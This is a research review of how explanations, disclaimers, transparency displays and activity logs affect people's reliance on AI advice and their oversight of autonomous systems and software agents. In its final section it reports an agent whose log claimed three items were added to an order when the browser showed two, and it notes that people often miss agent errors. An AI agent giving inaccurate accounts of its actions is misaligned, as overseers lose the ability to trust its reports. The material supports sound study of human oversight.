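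With the jars, leaving the answer implicit made people more cautious but unable to tell good advice from bad. The advice described how to estimate the number but omitted the final calculation. With the ordinary version, people moved more than halfway towards the advice in 80% of cases where it would have improved their estimate and 61% of cases where it would not. When they had to finish the calculation themselves, both figures were 45%. They also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had taken for their first estimate.

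People found the advice less helpful with any of the three designs than without them. With highlighting, they also thought the advice was less accurate and felt less confident. On the LSAT questions, people's confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or wrongly rejected the advice than after they made the right choice (p = 0.02).

### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

Highlighting can mark a statement as doubtful but can't show whether it is true. Links to sources helped people reject GPT-4o's wrong answers in an experiment described earlier, but users still have to find the relevant passage. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built an interface that finds these passages claim by claim for questions about scientific papers.

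A language model first splits the papers into single claims that a reader could check, and the program finds the sentences that support each one. When a user asks a question, one language model writes the answer and another splits it into claims in the same way. The program then matches the answer's claims with those from the papers. Clicking on a claim in the answer shows the matching claim and its evidence. Claims from the papers appear on teal cards if the answer includes them and on red cards if it doesn't, so the user can also see what was left out, which an ordinary citation can't show.

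The researchers tested PaperTrail with 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Each edited two drafts of about 300 words that a language model had written about missions to Mars, one with PaperTrail and one with ordinary links to source passages. PaperTrail lowered their trust in the language model from 4.22 to 3.68 out of 7 (p = 0.015), but they changed the drafts no more than before. The measure was

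reliance = 1 − (words added, deleted or replaced ÷ words in the longer version),

after removing common words such as "the". It was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with ordinary links.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues conclude that less trust did not lead to less reliance, and suggest that people lacked the time and energy to act on their doubts. But the measure of reliance counts words regardless of their meaning. Someone who corrects the one false number in a draft scores almost 1, while someone who rewrites every sentence but keeps the false number scores far lower. The experiment therefore shows that people did not edit more, but it doesn't show whether they corrected more errors.

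With the additional detail, usability ratings also fell from 5.05 to 4.48, and the system took about 90 seconds to answer a new question. The results exclude 12 of the 38 people who completed the study, some because delays had kept them from using the system properly. PaperTrail's matching can also fail. In a test on biomedical abstracts, the software found 88% of the claims that human annotators had marked, so even a careful user might miss an unsupported statement.

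With both kinds of link, the AI still gives the user a finished answer. In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI", which would give evidence for and against each option the user is considering, without recommending one. The doctor might ask about melanoma and see that the uneven colour supports it while the symmetrical shape counts against it, then ask the same about a harmless mole.

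Palod and colleagues' study of two-sided arguments only partly tests this idea, because people also saw the AI's answer. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to build such a system. In one, people make a provisional decision and the AI then criticises it, but people tend to dislike help that comes after they have decided. In the other, people revise their hypotheses step by step and see how the evidence fits each one, which seems to avoid this problem.

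Evaluative AI relies on users to weigh the evidence themselves. Someone who can't judge how much an uneven colour matters gains little from a balanced list, and the evidence on it may be wrong. Users also lose some of the benefit of an accurate AI when it withholds its verdict. This is a concern because people in the jar experiment ignored much of the good advice when they had to work out the answer themselves.

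### Changing what the explanation says

A less drastic approach keeps the recommendation but explains it more informatively. A counterfactual explanation usually gives a single value, such as "the AI would price this house above €300,000 if it had 120 square metres". An interval counterfactual gives a range, such as 110 to 130 square metres, which provides more information about how the AI behaves.

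*Improving understanding and trust in AI* tested this with 236 people who estimated house prices. People who saw the AI's price and an interval made estimates of their own that were closer to the true price than those of people who saw no explanation. Scores for each feature and single-value counterfactuals produced no significant improvement. However, the three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, so the paper's claim that intervals are clearly superior is too strong. None of the three made people better at predicting the AI's prices.

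In the last part of the study, people chose for each house whether the AI's estimate or their own should count. Intervals increased reliance only when people could see all the facts about a house. With three of the ten facts missing, every group chose the AI more than half the time. Perhaps the missing facts were already enough to make people leave the decision to the AI. People's own estimates tended to be worse than the AI's, so choosing it more often was sensible on average, but this doesn't show that they chose it for the right houses.

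Designers can also vary the form of the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis by Jingyi Sun, argues that no single form is enough for every task. When a model checks a claim against a document, highlights can show which words mattered, links between words can show which parts of the document the model matched with which parts of the claim, and a sentence can explain how they fit together. Sun combines these forms by using highlights to guide the written explanation, so that it stays closer to what influenced the model. This helps because fluent text can misrepresent those influences, but users still have to read the result. PaperTrail's users valued its detailed breakdown but found the interface harder to use.

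A contrastive explanation covers only the difference between the AI's choice and another option, so it is shorter than an ordinary explanation. Buçinca and colleagues designed one that addresses the mistake a user is likely to make. Their 628 participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. One of these people, Natalie, was 62 and wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. In the contrastive explanation, participants read that many people would choose resistance training for her, but that the AI recommended pilates because it does more for flexibility. An ordinary explanation listed everything in favour of pilates, including points on which the two exercises hardly differ.

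To find the likely mistake, the researchers trained one model on an expert's choices and another on laypeople's. A program compared the exercises the two models selected by intensity, goals and the person's preferences, and GPT-4 turned the differences into sentences.

Participants answered five questions alone, 14 with help and then five more alone to measure what they had learned. After adjusting for scores on the first five, people who had seen contrasts with a likely mistake got 47% of the last five right, compared with 39% after ordinary explanations and 32% without AI. The eight-point difference between the two kinds of explanation was significant (p = 0.02), but was less than half a question out of five. The contrasts did not make people less accurate while they had the AI's help.

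People shown a contrast with a randomly chosen exercise instead of the likely mistake scored 41%. This suggests that picking the right mistake helps, but the difference was only marginally significant. Another group chose an exercise first and then saw it compared with the AI's choice. They scored 43% and felt less competent and less free in their decisions than people who saw the likely mistake from the start.

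The comparison with people who had no AI is less reliable, because the researchers excluded participants who performed near chance level from the groups with AI but not from the group without it. The design can also teach people a bad lesson when the AI is wrong. On four of the 14 questions, the AI recommended the most common mistake and contrasted it with the second most common one, which would have misled a careful reader. The experiment measured learning immediately afterwards, and nobody knows whether the benefit lasts.

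### Training the user

Contrastive explanations teach people about the task. Feedback that shows the right answer after each decision can also teach them about the AI. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the experiments from Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis. They compared the joint performance of the person and the AI with the performance of whichever was better alone. Only 10 of the 74 studies had given any participants feedback.

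| Experiments with explanations | Number of results | Joint performance minus the better of the two | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 standard deviations | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With feedback | 24 | +0.30 standard deviations | −0.18 to 0.48 |

In experiments without explanations, feedback was not associated with better joint performance. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. For example, a doctor who learned each mole's true diagnosis might notice that the AI is often wrong when the heatmap is red on the surrounding skin. This is plausible, but none of the studies randomly assigned people to get feedback, and those that provided it may have differed in other ways. The interval for explanations with feedback also includes zero.

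*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that after only a few questions, people who got feedback adjusted their reliance on a language model to match its accuracy. Learning that a model is usually wrong leads people to rely on it less overall, but they also need to know which answers are wrong. According to the paper, feedback is often late or missing outside experiments. A doctor may wait weeks for a laboratory result, and may never learn what happened to a patient whose mole she judged harmless.

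A tutorial can describe the AI's typical errors in advance. Mozannar and colleagues tried this in 2023 with descriptions of the questions on which GPT-3.5 tended to fail, but people who had studied them did not answer exam questions more accurately with the model's help. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why. They define two quantities for any group of questions, such as linear equations:

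coverage = the model's wrong answers in the group ÷ all its wrong answers

error ratio = the model's wrong answers in the group ÷ its right answers in the group.

They consider a group worth teaching about if its error ratio, the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones, is at least 0.5. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in total, and gets 20 linear equations wrong and 40 right. The group's coverage, its share of all the model's errors, is 20% and its error ratio is 0.5, so it qualifies. But the model still gets two thirds of these equations right, so a user who stops consulting it on them gains only if they can solve more than two thirds on their own.

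This helps explain how a tutorial can teach people something true without improving their answers. Stringham and colleagues therefore measured whether people could tell when not to use the model. Twenty people, mostly doctoral students and their friends, judged 20 questions before and after studying the descriptions, and 18 of the participants improved. They may have improved partly through practice, since they saw the same questions twice and the study had no comparison group to rule this out.

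The descriptions also misled people on some subjects. Accuracy at predicting failures rose from 60% to 92% for elementary mathematics but fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios, apparently because people applied descriptions that didn't fit. Part of the problem may be the descriptions themselves. When the researchers tested the software Mozannar and colleagues had used to write them, it recovered known weaknesses of several models only moderately well.

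Tutorials also go out of date as models improve. On one set of school mathematics problems, five groups of questions were worth teaching for GPT-3.5, and they covered 37.6% of its errors. For the newer GPT-4o, only one group was worth teaching, and it covered 11.2% of the errors. If a better model's remaining errors are scattered over many kinds of question, a tutorial can't prepare people for most of them.

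### More selective or only more cautious?

Some designs make people follow both right and wrong advice less often, while others widen the gap between the two rates. The table sorts the designs whose experiments allow this comparison. The figures for cognitive forcing are approximate because the figure for right advice comes from the averages given earlier.

| Design and task | Change in right advice followed | Change in wrong advice followed | Change in the gap |
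|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer, LSAT | +5 points | −12 points | +17 |
| Implicit answer, LSAT | −8 | −19 | +11 |
| Cognitive forcing, meals | −5 | −16 | +11 |
| Highlighted uncertainty, LSAT | −14 | −18 | +4 |
| Implicit answer, jars | −35 | −16 | −19 |

The disclaimer helped people both accept good advice and reject bad advice, but the evidence for it is fragile. Links to sources and two-sided arguments also improved both in the experiments described earlier. Cognitive forcing made people more selective but led them to reject some good advice. Highlighting mostly made people more cautious. The implicit answer made people more selective in one task and less selective in another, even though the same people did both.

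Richer displays can instead raise reliance on all advice, good and bad, as the explanations in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* did. The AI in that study was right in 75% of cases, so people scored better simply by following it more often. Interval counterfactuals may work the same way, since they also made people choose the AI more often.

Whether a cautious design is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right. In the meal experiment, forcing added about 19 right answers per 100 wrong suggestions and lost about 5 right answers per 100 right suggestions. At those rates, forcing improves accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 79% of the time (19 ÷ 24), so a clinic whose AI is right 95% of the time would lose some accuracy by making doctors answer first. The clinic might still do so if the errors doctors catch are mostly melanomas that the AI called harmless.

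## Do explanations help people who work alongside autonomous machines?

The operator of a search drone can't pause to think, as a doctor can when checking an AI's label of "melanoma" against a photograph, because the drone keeps flying while the weather changes and the fuel runs down. The operator has to predict what the drone will do next, decide which parts of the search to leave to it, and take over before a mistake becomes serious. An explanation could help with any of these tasks, but reading it takes attention away from the drone and from the operator's own work.

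In their review of experiments, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) describe the "automation conundrum", in which supervisors become less likely to notice critical information and intervene effectively as a system becomes more reliable.

### What the machine is doing, why, and what comes next

Researchers in this field usually speak of agent transparency rather than explanation. An agent is a machine or program that acts with some independence, and it is transparent if its operator can see how it works. The idea builds on situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. A widely used model published by the US Army Research Laboratory in 2014 sorts the information on a display into three levels that match these steps. The table gives two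 examples from experiments.

| Level | What the display shows | Robot that follows a squad of soldiers | Program that recommends a vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the agent is doing and aims to do | Its current resources | How much speed, fuel and concealment matter |
| 2 | Why | Its priorities | Which vehicle it rates better on each point, and which conditions it considered |
| 3 | What it expects next | Its future resources, and how uncertain they are | How those conditions would affect each vehicle |

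Designers usually make the levels cumulative, so a level 3 display also shows levels 1 and 2. The explanations shown to doctors and laypeople in earlier experiments were mostly level 2. Level 3 matters more when the machine will keep acting after the person looks away.

### Choosing an unmanned vehicle

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) tested such displays in an experiment with 131 students. Each student had 200 missions and up to 25 seconds per mission to choose between two unmanned vehicles. A program recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time. The basic display showed how important each capability was, and the fuller one added levels 2 and 3.

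The fuller display could reveal an error, as in this invented mission. Suppose saving fuel matters most. Vehicle A needs 40 units and vehicle B needs 45, but rain on A's route adds 10, so B is the better choice. If the program leaves out the rain, it recommends A. The fuller display then shows a bar of 40 for A with no rain symbol above it, although the map shows rain on the route. A student who compares the two can catch the mistake.

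With the fuller display, students accepted more of the right recommendations, decided faster, reported slightly less workload and trusted the program more. But they didn't reject more of the wrong recommendations, even though the evidence was on the screen. They may have lacked the time to compare every symbol with the map. Some right recommendations also contained a harmless miscalculation, so spotting an error didn't prove that a recommendation was wrong.

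Half the students in the experiment were also told whether the program was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. When its confidence was lower, they rejected more wrong recommendations but also more right ones, so the labels brought no overall benefit.

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, pooled six of their group's experiments with this kind of task and again found that fuller displays raised acceptance of correct advice and made decisions faster and less demanding, but did not improve rejection of wrong advice. In one of the experiments, students accepted 92% of correct recommendations with the fuller display and 88% with the basic one. With a program that is right 80% of the time, that difference amounts to about three more correct decisions per 100 missions.

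This result may depend on how reliable the program is. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, fuller displays did help people reject wrong advice from a less reliable program, but not from a highly reliable one. People may check a display more carefully when they expect to find mistakes.

Tatasciore and colleagues also let students decide when to see the fuller display, hoping that people who asked for it would read it properly. Students chose it on only 41% of missions, although choosing it carried no penalty, and they used the advice no more accurately than with either fixed display. They asked for it more often on missions they rated difficult, but not on those where an error would cost them more money.

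In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested the extra information with and without a recommendation. The information improved decisions only when a recommendation came with it, although the researchers had expected it to help more when people had to work out the answer themselves. People seemed to study the information more closely without a recommendation, but their decisions didn't improve. The information may therefore work mainly by making good advice easier to accept.

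### When the machine is already at work

In the vehicle experiments, people still judged one recommendation at a time. In 11 of the 17 experiments that Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, people supervised a working machine or only watched it. Earlier reviews, such as Bhaskara's *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, had only about five experiments to draw on.

Transparency tended to help people who responded to proposals or supervised a machine they could take over. The evidence for people who only watched was weaker. Of the nine experiments that measured situation awareness, some found an improvement and others found none. Only two experiments found that transparency increased workload. Its effect on response times varied. With transparency, operators steered drones away from hazards sooner in one experiment but took longer to answer an agent's proposals in another.

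Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, found that transparency improved performance without increasing workload or slowing responses, whereas earlier research had found more workload and slower responses. A later dissertation on ships that avoid collisions by themselves, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, likewise found that transparency affected situation awareness and performance but not workload.

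In experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson, which the review describes, showing licensed nuclear control-room operators what the automation was doing helped in one setting but not in another. When the screens showed automatic activity next to each piece of equipment, operators responded faster to faults, noticed more irregularities and found the work less demanding. In another experiment, an agent started up the whole plant while separate displays listed its past and current steps. Operators with these displays were no better at completing the start-up, noticed fewer irregularities and checked the plant's own data less. They may have watched the displays instead of the plant, although the two experiments also differed in how much the automation did.

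Twelve of the 17 experiments in the review used students or other people without professional experience, and some had as few as ten participants.

### Building a house with a robot

In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) tested explanations while people were busy with their own part of a shared task. In the video game Minecraft, a person and a simulated robot built a house from 89 objects as quickly as they could. The robot gathered and crafted materials, but only the person could build. The two could not talk to each other, but the person could always see the robot's view.

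The robot used two small decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions. One inferred what the person was doing, and the other used that inference to choose the robot's next action. The researchers compared giving people no explanation, a short status phrase, or a diagram of the trees with the current path highlighted. These explanations were faithful because the trees were the robot's actual program.

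First, 48 people watched recorded games and answered questions whenever the screen went blank. Both explanations helped them understand the robot's decisions, but only the diagram helped them predict its next actions. Neither helped them perceive the current situation, which they could already see.

Then 30 other people built the house themselves. The researchers divided them into 13 novices and 17 experts by how fast they had built it alone. Novices finished sooner with the status phrase than with the diagram or no explanation, and the diagram did not help them. Experts took longer with explanations than without, and longer still when the display also included the robot's guesses about them.

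An explanation saves time only if it prevents more wasted work than it costs in reading. Suppose a player glances at it for three seconds every 20 seconds during a ten-minute build, which takes 90 seconds in all. A novice who would otherwise spend two minutes gathering wood that the robot is already collecting gains 30 seconds. An expert who would have wasted only half a minute loses a full minute. (These figures are invented.)

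People rated the robot as more intelligent and a better teammate when they saw the diagram, although the diagram did not make anyone faster.

The researchers divided people into novices and experts only after seeing two clusters in their building times, and both groups were small, so the difference between them needs confirmation. The robot was also designed to be cooperative, so the experiment shows how explanations affect coordination with a competent partner, but not whether they help people notice when a partner goes wrong.

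### A dashboard or a conversation about drone attacks

If a complex display takes too much effort to read, a chatbot could answer only the operator's question. Nguyen, Xuan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, with 57 people who had some experience of AI. Each person checked 20 past alerts from a system that detects cyberattacks on drones. The system was right on 14 alerts and wrong on six, and its stated confidence did not indicate which ones were wrong.

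One group saw only the system's verdicts. A second had a dashboard with SHAP scores, counterfactuals, charts of how each feature affected the verdict, and a tool for trying out other values. A third could put questions to a language model that answered using the same explanation methods.

| Measure | No explanation | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the system | 74% | 86% | 89% |
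| Switched to the system's verdict after disagreeing | 31% | 57% | 57% |
| Switched from a wrong first judgment to the system's right one | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept a right first judgment when the system was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Explanations improved accuracy but made people much more likely to abandon correct judgments. Reported trust was almost the same with the chatbot (4.23) as with the dashboard (4.20), so a trust questionnaire would not have revealed the difference in the fourth row.

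Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the chatbot carries a greater risk of over-reliance than the dashboard. Their statistical tests compare all three groups at once, so they don't establish that the chatbot and dashboard differ. With about 19 people per group and widely varying scores, a gap like the one between 29% and 11% could easily arise by chance. The difference between the chatbot and no explanation is much better supported.

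The averages also allow a more favourable reading of the dashboard. If people could only accept or reject each verdict, the figures imply that both kinds of explanation raised acceptance of correct verdicts from about 76% to 93%. Acceptance of wrong verdicts stayed at about 70% with the dashboard and rose to about 80% with the chatbot. When the system was wrong, the dashboard could have led some people to give up correct judgments while helping others drop a mistake they had shared with the system.

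### Deciding when to let the AI answer

Operators often don't know what a machine will do when they have to decide whether to let it act. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied this decision and the more familiar one of whether to accept its advice. They organised quiz tournaments for 23 experienced players, who formed nine teams and chose AI teammates from 16 systems.

In the first part of each round, people and AI systems raced to answer, and a wrong answer could cost the team points. Teams could mute an AI teammate to stop it from answering. One system was given a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the system.

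By the researchers' estimates, eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AI teammates than they would have by leaving them on. But teams chose the best moment to mute only 9% of the time and were too late 73% of the time, often after the AI had lost them points. To decide when to mute, they had only the AI's record so far and no explanation.

In the second part, teams agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AI teammates with confidence figures and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Always picking the better of the two AI answers would have scored 77.6%, so the teams achieved complementary performance. The question writers made this easier by choosing topics where people and AI had different weaknesses.

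When an explanation cited specific clues from the question, teams were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer for a right one. A player in one match said, "I trust [System 1's] citation more", and the team switched to the right answer. Players can check a cited clue against the question, so the result fits the idea that explanations help when people can use them to test an answer.

But the researchers did not assign explanations at random. Systems that cited clues may also have given better answers, or cited them mainly on easier questions. When teams revised an answer, observers recorded the explanation as the reason in only 4.4% of cases, and agreement between the AI systems in 54.8%.

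Players also responded to superficial features such as quotations, which were among the best predictors of which explanation they chose, although coherent reasoning was a better sign that the answer was right. Agreement could also mislead them. When a team's first answer was wrong and one AI teammate gave the same answer, the team failed to adopt the other AI teammate's correct answer 64.5% of the time.

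### Plans and activity logs from software agents

Software agents now browse websites, fill in forms and write code for their users. Many show a plan before they start and a log of their actions as they work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, that tested whether such displays help people find errors.

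The web agent Magentic-UI lets users edit its plan, watch the browser, read a log with screenshots and approve actions that can't be undone. In the first study, employees of a technology company ran three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it. The browser showed only two, and the participant could not have found the error by reading the log more carefully.

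The second study compared three kinds of summary for finished tasks. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary organized around the task's requirements. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the process looked reasonable. A sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried out each step correctly. People who checked written solutions for planted errors also did poorly when a plan came first.

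For the third study, the researchers built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster with it, but their accuracy did not improve meaningfully. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. The study had only 12 participants, so it may have missed a moderate gain in accuracy, but faster checking combined with misplaced confidence could be dangerous.

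These studies compared ways of presenting an agent's work, so they don't show how much a log helps compared with none. They also tested people mainly on results, and catching a wrong step before approving it may be harder or easier than judging a result. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite earlier work in which involving users in planning did not lead to appropriate trust. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a comparison of ways to supervise agents that use a computer. The choice of method had more effect on how often users encountered problematic actions than on how well they corrected them.

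*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) comes closer to studying supervision as it happens. Participants watched agents use websites with dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate visitors, for example through default settings or hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to be manipulated when they supervised the agent. But they had to divide their attention between its written plan and its live actions, and they became less aware of the dark patterns. The interface showed what the agent was doing but not why, so it provided level 1 transparency without level 2.

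Better layouts can make logs easier to search. In a test of *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about an agent's work in an average of 90 seconds each, compared with 145 seconds using an existing display. The questions tested whether they could find information, which is only the first step towards noticing a problem. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of programmers who check an agent's code, therefore separately measures how thoroughly people think they checked, what they did to check, and whether they fixed a defect the researchers had planted.

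In everyday work, many people don't read the whole log. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) interviewed 17 developers and found that they relied on spot checks and rules of thumb. Most worked at well-resourced technology firms and gave agents fairly small tasks, which are easier to review afterwards than long ones. In *Let the Agent Do It* (2026), 30.8% of the software practitioners surveyed said they reviewed changes step by step, and those interviewed tended to supervise an agent less closely as their confidence in it grew. One said that following an agent's reasoning too closely would turn a user who benefits from AI into "more of a maintainer of AI". The study concludes that displayed reasoning helps with oversight only when users can keep up with it and understand it.
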